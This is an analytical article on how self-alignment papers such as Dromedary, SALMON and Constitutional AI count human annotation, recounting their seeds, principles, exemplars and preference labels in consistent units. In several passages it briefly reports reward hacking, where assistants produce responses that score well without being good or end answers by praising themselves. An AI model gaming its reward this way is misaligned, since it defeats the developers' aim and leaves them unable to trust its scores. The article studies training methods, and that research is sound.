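# How self-alignment papers count human annotation effort

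## How self-alignment works and where people enter the process

Self-alignment turns a language model into an assistant by training it mainly on responses or judgements that it generates itself, with a small amount of human-written text to guide it. Its main selling point is that it needs little human annotation. *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2023) introduced an assistant called Dromedary and reported that it needed "fewer than 300 lines" of human annotation, whereas earlier systems such as InstructGPT and Alpaca had required at least 50,000 annotations from people or other models. IBM Research, which took part in the work, repeats the 300-line figure on its project page.

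That is a cut of more than 99 percent if it is read as a statement about labour. Whether that reading is right depends on what people do in each method, and when.

### What people do in RLHF

Both approaches start from a base model, a language model trained only to predict text. If a user types a question, the model may continue with an answer or with five more questions, because a document could plausibly go on either way.

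The usual way to turn a pretrained language model into an assistant is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Lecture 2* of a course on RLHF, Lambert begins the core pipeline with instruction tuning, then reward models, then reinforcement learning.

Instruction tuning trains a model on demonstrations, which are prompts paired with good answers for the model to imitate. In the classic version, people write both the prompts and the answers. Developers then fine-tune the base model on these pairs, continuing its training on a set much smaller than its original training data until it responds to requests in the same way.

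Preference labels come next. The model produces two responses to one prompt, and a person marks the better one. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes how this worked at Anthropic. For one dataset, crowdworkers picked the more helpful response. For a separate dataset on harm, they also had to write prompts that would bait the model into bad behaviour. Bai and colleagues estimate that RLHF typically uses tens of thousands of these labels.

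People cannot judge every response a model produces during training, so developers fit a reward model to the labels. This is a model that reads a prompt and a response and puts out a single number, its score for the response. For each labelled pair, training tries to make this quantity small:

loss = −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

Here x is the prompt, y⁺ the response the person preferred, y⁻ the other response, r the score, and σ a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the preferred response scores 2 and the other scores 1, the loss is about 0.31. If the scores are swapped, it is about 1.31. Minimizing the loss therefore pushes the scores into the order people chose, and no one has to label anything more during training.

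In the reinforcement learning step, the assistant writes responses to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers often subtract a penalty from the score that grows as the assistant's output probabilities move away from those of the model they started with. The loop runs without people at first, but the assistant tends to find responses that score well without being good, which researchers call reward hacking. The standard remedy is to collect more human labels. Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023) note in *SALMON*, a follow-up to the Dromedary paper, that the developers of Meta's LLaMA-2-Chat collected new preferences weekly, over five rounds, to keep the reward model matched to the assistant's current responses.

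### Dromedary's four stages

Sun and colleagues built Dromedary on LLaMA-65b, a base model with 65 billion parameters, and set out to do without the labelling described above.

Sun and colleagues first needed requests for the model to answer. They generated most of them with Self-Instruct, an existing technique for expanding a small set of tasks into a large one. It starts from 175 hand-written tasks. The base model writes similar tasks, a filter removes poor or repetitive ones, and the rest join the pool for the next round. Sun and colleagues also added 20 seed prompts of their own, each tied to a type of question that a model with fixed knowledge cannot answer or is likely to get wrong, such as questions about future events or questions that call for legal expertise. The base model proposed topics for each type and then wrote questions on those topics. Self-Instruct yielded 267,597 prompts,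 and the second procedure yielded 99,121. In this step, people wrote only the seeds and the instructions for expanding on them.

Sun and colleagues apply the principles at the answering stage by putting one long, fixed text in front of every request. It opens with 16 rules for the assistant, such as admitting when it lacks information and asking for clarification if a question is ambiguous. Five exemplars then show the rules in use. In one, a user asks who the US president is in 2025. In a line of "internal thoughts", the assistant notes that its knowledge ends in 2021 and picks out rules 3 (helpful), 7 (candor) and 12 (dated knowledge), then gives a cautious reply. Because a base model continues the pattern it is given, it responds to the new request with thoughts, a choice of rules and an answer.

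People wrote every word of that fixed text, and they had to keep it short. It takes up around 1,800 tokens (the word fragments in which a model reads text), which left so little room that Sun and colleagues capped each output at 256 tokens. They called the assistant Watson at this stage because the name uses fewer tokens than Dromedary, and swapped the names afterwards. The rules used in the prompt are in the appendix, and the ethics rule quoted in the body of the paper is a tidier version of the one used there.

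Sun and colleagues fine-tuned the base model on the 258,878 pairs of requests and answers that remained after filtering, with the rules, exemplars and internal thoughts removed. They call this stage principle engraving. The model learned to answer as if the rules were in its prompt, so users no longer had to use 1,800 tokens on them. The fine-tuned model did better on alignment benchmarks than the base model with the full prompt. People contributed little at this stage apart from running the training and writing a short introduction for the assistant.

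In preliminary testing, Sun and colleagues found that the engraved model's replies were often too brief, and that it sometimes recited Wikipedia passages without answering the question. So they added a fourth stage, verbose cloning. They wrote another prompt, describing an "extensive" Dromedary that gives long, well-organised replies, and used it to generate 358,777 longer responses from the engraved model. They then trained the base model on these responses. In this stage, people both read outputs and judged them not good enough, and wrote a prompt to improve them.

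### Constitutional AI and SALMON

Dromedary gives the model its principles before it answers. Constitutional AI, which came first and which Sun and colleagues name as an inspiration, applies principles to a response the model has already written. Bai and colleagues began with an assistant that RLHF had made helpful but not harmless, and gave it prompts designed to elicit harmful replies. They then had it criticise its own reply using a randomly drawn principle and rewrite the reply, four times for each prompt. They fine-tuned a pretrained model on the rewritten replies, mixed with some ordinary helpful ones, to produce the starting point for a second phase. That phase is RLHF, except that a model instead of a crowdworker compares two responses for harm. The model reads the conversation, a principle and the two responses, marked (A) and (B), and the probabilities it gives to the two options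 become the label. People wrote the principles, 16 for each phase, and worked examples to accompany them. They also provided preference labels for helpfulness, both to train the initial assistant and to mix with the model-made labels on harm, so the method removes human preference labelling only for harm.

The reward model in either RLHF or Constitutional AI takes only a prompt and a response as input. The one in SALMON, the method behind Dromedary-2, also takes principles. To build it, Sun and colleagues sampled pairs of responses from an assistant and had the same assistant compare each pair under one principle at a time. They repeated each comparison with the order swapped and averaged the scores, in case the assistant favoured one position. Each training example for the reward model then combined a prompt and its two responses with a random selection of principles, some of them reversed,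 and the label followed the principle that separated the responses most. For example, response A might score 2 for being concise, 3 for being ethical and 6 for being specific, while B scores 1, 5 and 5. If the ethics principle is reversed, A leads by two points on that principle and by one on each of the others, so A becomes the preferred response. A reward model trained on many such examples learns to score by whatever principles appear in its prompt, including new ones. A person still has to notice if the assistant starts to hack the reward, but a developer can then write a sentence against the habit, where an RLHF team would collect more labels.

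### The text that remains and the work behind it

All of these methods leave some human-written text that a paper can count. The annotation count is the number of human-written items or labels that a paper reports as its supervision. Development effort is a separate quantity, the human time spent drafting, testing and revising prompts and principles, including time spent on discarded drafts.

In RLHF, the number of annotations loosely tracks human effort. Each preference label requires a person to read two responses and choose between them, so ten thousand more labels mean roughly ten thousand more acts of reading and choosing. (RLHF also takes development effort, such as writing instructions for labellers.) The number of principles is a poorer measure of effort, because rewriting a principle takes work but doesn't change the count. Sixteen principles could have taken an afternoon or months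 of trial and error. Sun and colleagues describe brainstorming theirs, with ideas from Constitutional AI, Microsoft's Bing chatbot and research on prompting. Bai and colleagues chose theirs in what they call "a fairly ad hoc and iterative way", which suggests that there were earlier versions.

The principle about thoroughness changed between Dromedary and Dromedary-2. In Dromedary's prompt, rule 6 permits the assistant to add relevant details and cover several aspects of a subject in depth, and rule 14 requires it to set out extensive arguments from both sides of a controversy. SALMON's list for comparing pairs of responses has a single principle, "Comprehensive", which covers both points in very similar words and is almost certainly a merger of the two rules. It turns rule 6's permission into a requirement, since the assistant "should" now offer extensive detail, whatever the request. The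 list for the reinforcement learning itself adds an opening condition, "For information-seeking tasks", and otherwise repeats the principle word for word.

The condition is sensible, because a reward model that favours extensive detail everywhere will also favour it when the user wants a short poem or the answer to a sum. But somebody had to think of adding it, and that could have happened in at least two ways. A researcher may have spotted the problem in a minute or so. Or a trial run on a 70-billion-parameter model may have produced padded answers, which people then had to read and diagnose before they could reword anything. The lists record only the final wordings, so they don't show which happened, and the annotation count is one principle either way.

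Sun and colleagues wrote a different SALMON rule, "The AI should avoid commenting its own response," after reading outputs in which the assistant had begun to end its answers by praising them.

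## What the published numbers count

The "fewer than 300 lines" behind Dromedary consist of 195 seed prompts, 16 principles and five exemplars, for a total of 216 items. Sun and colleagues print the principles, the exemplars and 20 of the seed prompts in their appendices and link to the other 175, so anyone can recount them in a different unit.

The word "line" suits a principle, which is usually one sentence, but not an exemplar, which is a whole conversation. Three of the 216 items are about the weather, which makes them easy to compare.

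| Item | What people wrote | Lines | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principle 9 (static) | "Watson is a static model and cannot provide real-time information." | 1 | 10 |
| Seed prompt | A topic (weather), a type of question (one that needs real-time information) and an example, "what is the weather like in New York?" | 1 | 14 |
| Exemplar | A user asks about the weather. In its internal thoughts, the assistant notes that the question needs current information and picks rules 3, 7 and 9. It replies that it has no weather data and suggests a website, an app or the news. The user praises the answer and closes the topic, and the assistant thanks them. | 8 | 105 |

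Each row adds one to the total, though the exemplar is about ten times as long as the principle. The exemplar is also harder to write, because someone has to invent a request, decide which of the 16 rules apply to it and compose a reply that obeys them. In another exemplar, about sorting a list of numbers, the user asks a follow-up question and the assistant has a second set of thoughts, so the five exemplars contain six annotated replies.

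Three items on the weather were not enough to prevent errors on the topic. In one of the failures that Sun and colleagues print, the finished model is asked almost the same question as the seed prompt and replies with New York's population and land area.

### Dromedary in lines, words and tokens

In the recount below, a line ends where the writer pressed return, and blank lines don't count. The word counts leave out the labels on the principles and the field names in the seed files.

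| Part | Items | Lines | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds from Self-Instruct | 175 | 175 | about 14,000, including answers |
| Seeds by Sun and colleagues | 20 | 20 | about 340 |
| Principles | 16 | 16 | about 275 |
| Exemplars | 5 | about 40 | about 660 |
| Total | 216 | about 250 | about 15,000 |

The claim of fewer than 300 lines is accurate if each seed task counts as one line, whatever its length. The principles and exemplars, with the few sentences that introduce them, come to about 1,000 words, or around 1,800 tokens by Sun and colleagues' count. The exemplars make up nearly two thirds of those words but only 2 percent of the 216 items.

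The total also combines new items with reused ones. Sun and colleagues wrote 41 of the 216 items for Dromedary. The other 175, or 81 percent, are seeds from the earlier Self-Instruct project. Those seeds also account for most of the words, if their answers belong in the count.

The amount of human writing in the 175 seeds depends on what a seed is, and Sun and colleagues describe the same seeds in two ways. The Dromedary paper calls them "seed prompts" or "manually-written instructions", while SALMON calls them query-response pairs. The seed file supports the second description. A copy on Hugging Face, *self-instruct-seed*, is 111 kilobytes. Roughly a quarter of that is field names and task labels, and at six characters a word the rest comes to about 14,000 words.

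Each task has an instruction, sometimes an input, and a written answer. In the copy that Hugging Face displays, task 134 asks for the missing word in a sentence about the Houston Rockets, and the answer is "basketball". Task 119 asks for an article based on an outline about good habits for children, and the answer is the full article, which is more than 500 words long, or about twice the combined length of Dromedary's 16 principles. The raw file stores one task per line, so "basketball" and the article each count as one.

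The word "prompts" can reasonably be defended, because Dromedary needed only the requests from Self-Instruct. Its answers came from the base model, which was given the principles and exemplars. In SALMON, Sun and colleagues similarly credit the Dromedary method with removing the need for response demonstrations. If the base model never saw the seed answers, the 175 seeds amount to a few thousand words of instructions and inputs. But if it saw them while inventing new tasks, people's answers helped shape the new requests, and "prompts" understates what people supplied. The count is 175 in both cases, so settling this requires checking the text that went into the model.

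### One column with several units

Sun and colleagues compare Dromedary with earlier assistants in a table whose main column is headed "Total Annotations". Five of its entries are listed below, with the unit counted in each.

| System | Figure | One unit is |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 77K | a prompt, with or without a human label |
| Alpaca | 52K | an answer from OpenAI's model Text-Davinci-003 |
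| Vicuna | 70K | a conversation that a user had with ChatGPT and shared |
| Dolly-V2 | 15K | a prompt and answer from an employee of the company Databricks |
| Dromedary | < 300 lines | a line of text |

Sun and colleagues are open about mixing the two, since their caption uses the phrase "human/teacher supervisions", where a teacher is a model whose outputs another model learns to imitate. But a reader who skims the column will see 52,000 next to 300 and take both as amounts of human work.

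Alpaca is the strangest comparison. Its developers also used Self-Instruct, with Text-Davinci-003 writing the tasks and answers. If we count the way Sun and colleagues do for Dromedary, humans contributed 175 seeds and about one prompt to Alpaca, which is fewer items than Dromedary's 216.

Sun and colleagues answer that Text-Davinci-003 owed its behaviour to extensive human supervision and that a model copying it inherits that dependence, whereas Dromedary started from a base model. This difference is real, but it is a reason to report the number of human labels behind Text-Davinci-003, for which the table gives only a question mark. The 52,000 measures how much Alpaca's developers copied from Text-Davinci-003, which has no fixed relation to how much human labelling that model needed.

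The figures can also differ between papers by the same people. The Dromedary table lists 161K annotations for OpenAssistant, an assistant trained on data from volunteers. SALMON lists 69,614 demonstrations and 39,670 preference labels, a total of 109,284. The two figures presumably count different things, but neither table includes a definition that would explain the gap.

### What InstructGPT's 77K contains

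InstructGPT is the best-documented entry, and a good one to take apart. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to label data for it. They list three training sets, measured in prompts:

- 12,725 prompts for which contractors wrote demonstrations
- 33,207 prompts for which contractors ranked several responses from the model
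- 31,144 prompts for the reinforcement learning step, with no human labels

These add up to 77,076, which is almost certainly where the 77K comes from. If so, 40 percent of it is unlabelled requests that OpenAI's customers typed into a web interface.

Without those requests, InstructGPT's total is 45,932, below the "at least 50K human/teacher annotations" that Sun and colleagues say InstructGPT or Alpaca required. Alpaca reaches that number, but with machine-written answers, so by this count neither system had 50,000 human annotations.

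Including the unlabelled prompts is not obviously wrong, since Dromedary's own count consists mostly of seed prompts, and a table that includes prompts for one system should include them for the other. But the two kinds of prompt took very different amounts of work. Sun and colleagues had to devise 20 types of difficult question and write an example of each. OpenAI's customers wrote their prompts while using a product, and OpenAI added them to the training set after filtering out duplicates and personal details.

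The 77K includes unlabelled prompts, which inflates it as a measure of labelling, but it also counts each ranked prompt only once. For each of the 33,207 ranked prompts, a contractor ranked between four and nine responses. Ranking K responses yields K(K − 1)/2 pairs in which one response beats the other, so each prompt produced between six and 36 pairs. OpenAI trained the reward model on all of these pairs, which numbered between about 199,000 and 1.2 million. Ouyang and colleagues say that the number of pairs was an order of magnitude larger than the number of prompts.

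Counting pairs, in turn, overstates the work. Someone who ranks nine responses reads nine texts and puts them in order, and doesn't make 36 separate decisions. The number of responses that contractors ranked may be the fairest unit. The same work comes out as 33,207 prompts, between about 133,000 and 299,000 responses, or more than a million pairs.

The 77K also excludes the validation sets, which contractors labelled to check the models. These sets contain another 1,653 prompts with demonstrations and 17,887 with rankings. Adding them would bring InstructGPT back above 50,000 labelled prompts, to 65,472.

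Demonstrations also vary in length. InstructGPT's contractors answered both their own prompts and customers' prompts. For their own prompts, half of the demonstrations were 18 tokens or shorter, and the average was 38. For customers' prompts, the average was 88. A Dromedary exemplar averages about 130 words, which is well over 200 tokens at nearly two tokens a word, although that includes the user's side of the conversation. Because an exemplar is much longer than a typical InstructGPT demonstration, the ratio of thousands of demonstrations to five exemplars exaggerates the difference in how much people wrote, though that difference is still large.

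### SALMON's six demonstrations and zero preferences

The comparison table in SALMON is better in three ways. Sun and colleagues replaced the single column with two, one for demonstrations and one for preference labels. They left out models that learned from a stronger model's answers, such as Alpaca. They also stopped counting prompts, for their own model and the others in the table, so the entry for InstructGPT is now 12,725 demonstrations and 33,207 preferences, without its unlabelled prompts.

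The entries that matter most are for Dromedary-2 and LLaMA-2-Chat, the assistant that Meta built from the same 70-billion-parameter base model.

| | Demonstrations | Preference labels | Principles (no column in the original) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-Chat | 27,540 | 1,418,091 | – |
| Dromedary-2 | 6 | 0 | 31 |

Sun and colleagues disclose the 31 principles and six exemplars in the abstract, but the table omits the principles. This omission matters because SALMON uses the principles in place of the preference labels used in RLHF. A column that counts only preference labels will show zero for any method that replaces them with written rules, however much work the rules took.

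RLHF still uses far more human annotation when the principles are counted. LLaMA-2-Chat used 1,445,631 demonstrations and labels in total, about 241,000 times the six exemplars and about 39,000 times the 37 exemplars and principles combined. These ratios don't mean much, because a principle and a preference label are different kinds of thing. A label settles one comparison, whereas Sun and colleagues applied each judging principle to pairs of responses for about 9,800 prompts, so one sentence written by a person produced thousands of machine-made judgements. This makes the method efficient, but it also means that a badly worded principle does more damage than a careless label.

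The count of 31 principles also leaves unclear whether a principle is one text or two. Each principle in the reward model's training data has a negative version, which Sun and colleagues defined as a separate text. The positive version of "Concise" calls for a response that deals with the task efficiently and succinctly. The negative version calls for a response that avoids the task or the question, which is closer to the opposite of helpful than of concise.

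Sun and colleagues write in SALMON that they built Dromedary-2 by "only manually crafting" six exemplars and 31 principles. But in the project's documentation (copied on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software), the developers say they took one of the six exemplars directly from FastChat, the codebase behind Vicuna. They therefore wrote at most five themselves. Dromedary-2 did not use the 195 seed prompts because it took its requests from existing collections. The zero refers only to new labels, since Sun and colleagues also used 160,000 existing human preferences to pretrain the reward model.

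Each LLaMA-2-Chat preference label took more work than choosing between two responses. Meta's annotators also wrote the prompt and marked how much better the chosen response was on a four-step scale. When labelling for safety, they also recorded whether each response was safe. The conversations averaged 3.9 turns. For the 27,540 demonstrations, annotators wrote both the prompt and the answer.

Meta's figures exclude reused data as well. The company started instruction tuning with public datasets and trained its reward models partly on other people's preference data. The 1,418,091 comparisons are only those Meta collected itself. So both rows of the SALMON table include new annotation and exclude reused annotation, which at least makes them consistent.

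The InstructGPT row is less consistent with the rest. Its 33,207 "preferences" are prompts with ranked responses, whereas Meta's 1,418,091 are single comparisons between two responses. If both are counted in pairs of responses, Meta collected between 1.2 and 7 times as many as OpenAI, rather than the 43 times implied by the printed figures.

### Units in later self-alignment papers

Later researchers have mostly picked units of their own, and the numbers they report run from tens of thousands down to zero.

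*Kun* (2024), a self-alignment method for Chinese, is at the top of the range. It started with 26,000 instruction-output pairs that people had annotated and put through strict quality control, nearly as many demonstrations as Meta collected for LLaMA-2-Chat. The label "self-alignment" evidently doesn't guarantee a small count. Here it describes how the developers produced the rest of the training data.

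*Kun* builds on *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, in which Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) at Meta trained a model on reversed question-and-answer pairs to guess which request a given text would answer. They ran it on 502,000 passages from the web, had another model rate the resulting pairs on a five-point scale, and kept about 42,000 of the best. To start the process, they used 3,200 seed examples from OpenAssistant.

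Each seed is an instruction with a complete human answer. Li and colleagues used only answers that human raters had ranked first among the alternatives, so the count of 3,200 seeds leaves out the raters' reading and ranking. The seeds average about 1,200 characters and total roughly 650,000 words. The seed set has 15 times as many items as Dromedary's 216 and more than 40 times as many words.

"Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation" includes a comparison table that usefully separates "Annotated Examples" from "Total Examples". Its 65-billion-parameter model has 3k annotated examples and 45k in total. But the annotated column counts different kinds of annotation together, as other such counts do. LLaMA-2-Chat's 1.4 million are nearly all preference labels, while the 3k seeds are all demonstrations. In the other 42,000 examples, the model wrote the requests, but the answers are passages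 that people wrote for websites, so these examples are not machine-written in the way that Dromedary's training data is.

Guo, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Instruction-Free LLM Self-Alignment with Limited Samples*, got the figure below 100, counting question-and-answer pairs from the area in which the model should improve, such as safety or truthfulness. Without being given any principles, the model looks up the pairs most similar to each new question, imitates them in its answer, and then trains on the results. The figure is for one area, so improving a model in several areas may need several sets of pairs.

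Guo and colleagues say they dropped principles partly because of the labour involved. They say Dromedary's 16 principles took considerable domain knowledge and had to be designed and refined by hand. Their objection, that a short list can take a long time to write, comes from researchers who were competing on the same measure. However, they put no figure on the labour, and their own method is open to a similar objection. They say people annotated or selected the initial examples, and selecting 100 good examples may mean reading far more than 100.

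*Self-Judge* (2024) also understates Dromedary's own figure. In a summary of earlier research, it says that Self-Instruct used "just 175 human-labeled examples" and that Sun and colleagues achieved alignment "with as few as five labeled examples". The five are Dromedary's exemplars. This count omits the principles and the 175 seeds, which Dromedary also used and which *Self-Judge* counted as human-labelled examples for Self-Instruct one sentence earlier. A reader who met Dromedary through *Self-Judge* would think that it needed 35 times less human input than Self-Instruct. It actually needed everything on the Self-Instruct list except perhaps the answers, plus 41 more items.

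Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) say in *I-SHEEP* that their method lets models "continuously self-align from scratch with nothing". In each round, a model writes prompts, answers them, scores its answers and trains the base model on those that pass a threshold. The inputs include a small seed dataset, the prompt that Alpaca's developers wrote for generating tasks, rules for filtering out poor results, and scoring criteria. Liang and colleagues also tried three versions of the scoring prompt. Their phrase elsewhere in the paper, "minimal external signal", describes the method better.

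In one respect, Liang, Qu and colleagues use less human text in *I-SHEEP* than Sun and colleagues use in Dromedary, because their model answers its prompts without principles or exemplars. But they also describe Dromedary as similar to the first round of their own method. Sun and colleagues counted this sort of input as 300 lines, while Liang, Qu and colleagues counted it as nothing. The word "nothing" was still in the abstract when they presented the paper in 2025 at a workshop of ICLR, a major machine learning conference. The most charitable reading is that it means no *new* annotation. On that basis, Dromedary's count would be 41 items.

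### Rubrics and constitutions

The scoring criteria in *I-SHEEP* and the five-point scale in Li and colleagues' rating prompt are both rubrics, written standards for grading a response. Neither team counts its rubric in the headline figure, although the rubric determines which examples the model learns from.

Counting the criteria would help, but only alongside the number of prompts each one applies to. "Ten criteria per response" could mean that the same ten criteria apply to every response, or that experts write ten separate criteria for each of 1,000 prompts. The total is ten in the first case and 10,000 in the second. The second is much closer to ordinary annotation, because every new prompt needs new human writing.

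Long constitutions are even harder to count. Most of the principles in Constitutional AI were a sentence or two long, so counting them gave a rough idea of how much Anthropic had written. Sun and colleagues note in the Dromedary paper that Claude's constitution had at least 58 rules by 2023. In January 2026, Anthropic announced in *Claude's new constitution* that it was replacing its list of standalone principles with explanations of why Claude should act in certain ways, while keeping firm rules for some high-stakes cases.

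There is no sensible way to measure such a document by its number of rules. Counting only the firm rules gives a small number and leaves out most of the text used in training, while counting every sentence gives a large number because a rule, the reason for it and an exception to it become three separate items.

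## Human-written text and data left out of the count

An annotation count covers only the items that researchers decided to count. Readers can find the others by checking each model in the pipeline, including the reward model, which is easy to forget. For each one, they need to know which earlier model its training started from, who wrote the prompts, responses and labels, and what instructions or hand-set rules shaped them. This information is seldom in the abstract, and most of it is in dataset paragraphs, footnotes, code and the appendices that print the prompts.

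Human input that affects only a model's test scores should be left out of the count of what it took to train the model. For example, researchers may add two sample conversations to a finished model's prompt to help it through a benchmark. Removing them leaves the model unchanged, so they should be reported with the score instead.

The web pages and books used to train a base model are also human writing. A comparison of annotation effort can leave them out when both systems start from the same base model, as Dromedary-2 and LLaMA-2-Chat do.

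### Dromedary's other prompts

Sun and colleagues print or link to the following inputs in their appendices, but include none of them in Dromedary's 216 items.

| Input | Size | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions for generating topics and questions, partly from Alpaca | about 200 words | Training |
| The assistant's introduction of itself | about 100 words | Training |
| Prompt for longer answers | about 350 words | Training |
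| Modified example pairs from Vicuna | 910 pairs | Training |
| Two example conversations | nearly 400 words | Evaluation only |
| Question formats for two multiple-choice benchmarks | about 60 words | Evaluation only |

The most important omission is the prompt for longer answers, which shaped every response in the final round of training. It is longer than the 16 principles combined and repeats three of them almost word for word (on being engaging, reasoning rigorously and covering a subject in depth). The developers seem to class it as annotation, since they keep it in the folder that, according to the project documentation copied on Ecosyste.ms, holds all the human annotations.

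Counting these prompts makes little difference to the claim of "fewer than 300 lines". The three that affected training add 25 to 45 lines to the roughly 250 already counted, depending on whether headings and placeholders are included, which keeps the total just under 300. Self-Instruct also needs its own instructions, for which Sun and colleagues followed Alpaca's recipe, and including those could push the total over 300.

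The 910 pairs would exceed the limit by themselves, since they outnumber the counted items by more than four to one. Sun and colleagues call them "dummy data" and used them to teach the model its own name. They trained the intermediate model on these pairs, and that model then wrote the answers used to train the final one, so the pairs affected the finished Dromedary indirectly. The pairs are probably a few questions and answers in many wordings, in which case 910 overstates the writing involved. Although learning a name has little to do with alignment, each pair is a prompt with an answer for the model to imitate, which makes it a demonstration, and the headline claim does not exclude demonstrations of this kind. The training code for Dromedary-2 mixes in a similar file, although the SALMON paper reports six demonstrations.

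Sun and colleagues used the two example conversations only at test time. They added them to the prompt to improve Dromedary's answers to a set of questions from Vicuna's developers, which GPT-4 then graded. One conversation is about a coding problem, and the other, from FastChat, is about renewable energy. Sun and colleagues also report Dromedary's scores without the conversations.

### Fewer counted items and more human data

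The published count fell from 216 items for Dromedary to 37 for Dromedary-2, while the number of prompts that came from people rose from 195 to about 150,000.

Sun and colleagues stopped generating requests and took them from existing collections. About 90,000 came from ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users chose to share. Another 10,000 came from Databricks employees and 10,000 from OpenAssistant's volunteers. The last 40,000 came from OpenOrca, which draws its prompts from older research datasets. Sun and colleagues kept only the first request in each conversation and discarded the answers. For reinforcement learning, they added 7,500 mathematics problems. They also used about 9,800 opening prompts from OpenAssistant to create comparisons for the reward model, and some of these may be among the 10,000 OpenAssistant requests.

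SALMON's comparison table leaves prompts out of the count for every system. This is defensible, because a prompt doesn't show a model what a good answer looks like. But the Dromedary paper did count prompts, which made up 195 of its 216 items. Counting the same way would bring Dromedary-2's total to over 150,000.

The 31 principles are also an undercount. Sun and colleagues got 31 by adding 17 rules for answering to 14 for SALMON, and the 14 match their list for reinforcement learning. They used a separate list of ten principles to compare pairs of responses, and five of those are worded differently from any of the 14. Another three principles, which they wrote after seeing the model hack its reward, are on neither list. Adding these eight gives 39 differently worded principles, or 49 with the negative versions of the ten.

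Some human guidance in SALMON isn't text at all. The assistant that compared responses sometimes had trouble telling which was more helpful, so Sun and colleagues added a bonus for length to the reward:

bonus = c × (tokens in the response / 1024)

They set c to 5 for general questions and to −2 for reasoning questions. A response of 512 tokens gains 2.5 points if the question is general and loses 1 point if it is a mathematics problem. Their justification is that users and RLHF-trained assistants tend to prefer longer responses, and they cite other people's research for this. A finding about human preferences thus entered the training as a single number, which would not be included in any annotation count. A second bonus rewards the model for replying in the language of the prompt.

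The appendix to the SALMON paper confirms that the sixth exemplar came from FastChat and links to the line of code. In the exemplar, a user asks for ideas for a ten-year-old's birthday party, and the assistant offers eight, with an opening and a closing sentence. Sun and colleagues wrote at most the text around this answer, such as the internal thoughts in which the assistant picks rules 2, 3 and 15. The other five exemplars are revised versions of Dromedary's.

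This borrowing had a large effect for its size. Sun and colleagues wanted answers that start with an overview, go into detail and end with a summary, and the FastChat example follows that structure. With the new exemplars, they found they could drop verbose cloning and its 350-word prompt for longer answers.

### How people made the "synthetic" preferences

The largest omission from SALMON's table is a set of 320,000 existing preferences. Sun and colleagues trained the reward model on these before training it on comparisons made with the principles. Half came from HH-RLHF, a public dataset in which Anthropic's crowdworkers chose between two responses from a model. The other half, which the paper calls "synthetic", came from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP).

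Reddit users, rather than a model, made the preference judgements in the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP). It holds 385,000 collective human preferences in 18 subject areas, from cooking to legal advice (Hugging Face, *Stanford Human Preferences Dataset (SHP)*). Each example has a post with a question or instruction and two comments replying to it. The label comes from the community's votes for and against each comment (Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta, 2025, *Stanford Human Preferences (SHP)*).

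A raw vote count would be misleading, because an early comment has more time to collect votes. *Predicting Helpful Responses* (Stevens, 2023) reports that the dataset's creators therefore kept pairs in which the later comment had received more support. If a comment posted at noon has 10 points and one posted at three o'clock has 40, readers evidently preferred the second, since it did better with less exposure. If the noon comment has the 40 points, it may lead only because it was posted earlier.

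People wrote the questions and both responses in SHP, and people cast the votes. SHP contains more human writing than HH-RLHF does. *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models (2024)*, a survey of such datasets, contrasts the two, describing SHP as relying only on human-written data. Sun and colleagues describe all their training datasets as collections of prompts without demonstrations, which doesn't fit SHP because it contains human answers.

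Calling SHP "synthetic" is defensible in one sense, because a rule turned votes into labels and nobody had to compare two comments side by side and choose. That is a good reason to list SHP separately from HH-RLHF, but not to treat it as machine-made.

### Recounting both sides by one rule

Adding HH-RLHF to Dromedary-2's side changes the comparison with LLaMA-2-Chat from 0 against 1,418,091 to 160,000 against 1,418,091, or roughly 1 to 9.

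Sun and colleagues can reasonably reply that the labels already existed and were free to use, so Dromedary-2 needed no new ones. The paper discloses them in its account of the data and cites Meta's use of public preferences as precedent. Its abstract correctly claims only that the method reduces reliance on collecting *online* preferences, meaning fresh labels on the current model's own responses, which is a narrower claim than the count of zero implies.

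The reply also shows that 1 to 9 isn't a fair ratio, because it includes reused data for one system and not for the other. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on the model, lists seven outside datasets with a total of 1,502,812 comparisons, more than Meta collected itself. (The printed total for all the data, 2,919,326, is 1,577 lower than the sum of the rows.) Over two thirds of the outside comparisons come from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. The list includes HH-RLHF and SHP. It also includes a dataset of 33,139 comparisons that Meta labels synthetic, which the recount below leaves out.

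| What counts | Dromedary-2 | LLaMA-2-Chat | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| New labels only | 0 | 1,418,091 | – |
| New labels and HH-RLHF | 160,000 | 1,584,444 | 1 to 10 |
| All labels from people asked to judge responses | 160,000 | 1,774,402 | 1 to 11 |
| The same, plus preferences from online forums | 320,000 | 2,887,764 | 1 to 9 |

In the last three rows, the figures for LLaMA-2-Chat are upper limits, because Meta used only samples of most of the outside data. It trained one reward model for helpfulness, on all its own helpfulness comparisons and a sample of everything else. It trained another for safety, on all its own safety comparisons and all 43,966 of Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons, with a little helpfulness data mixed in. LLaMA-2-Chat therefore learned from at least 1.46 million human comparisons. Dromedary-2 used between about an eleventh and a fifth as many, depending on the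 rule and the size of Meta's samples.

That still reduces annotation substantially, but it doesn't support every claim in the SALMON paper. Sun and colleagues ask whether feedback from AI can "fully replace" RLHF in aligning a model from scratch, and say their results definitively confirm that it can. They also criticise earlier methods, including Constitutional AI, because those methods "inherit the heavy dependency on the human-annotated preferences" behind their starting models. By that standard, Dromedary-2 has inherited a dependency too, possibly on many of the same labels, since the helpfulness data for Constitutional AI came from the Anthropic project that produced HH-RLHF.

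Tests by Sun and colleagues suggest that the human preferences improved the reward model a lot. They measured how often several models' choices of the better of two responses matched those of Anthropic's crowdworkers. Guessing would match about 50 percent of the time.

| Judge | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Dromedary-2's assistant before reinforcement learning, acting as judge | 68.4% | 54.3% |
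| Reward model trained only on HH-RLHF and SHP | 71.8% | 70.3% |
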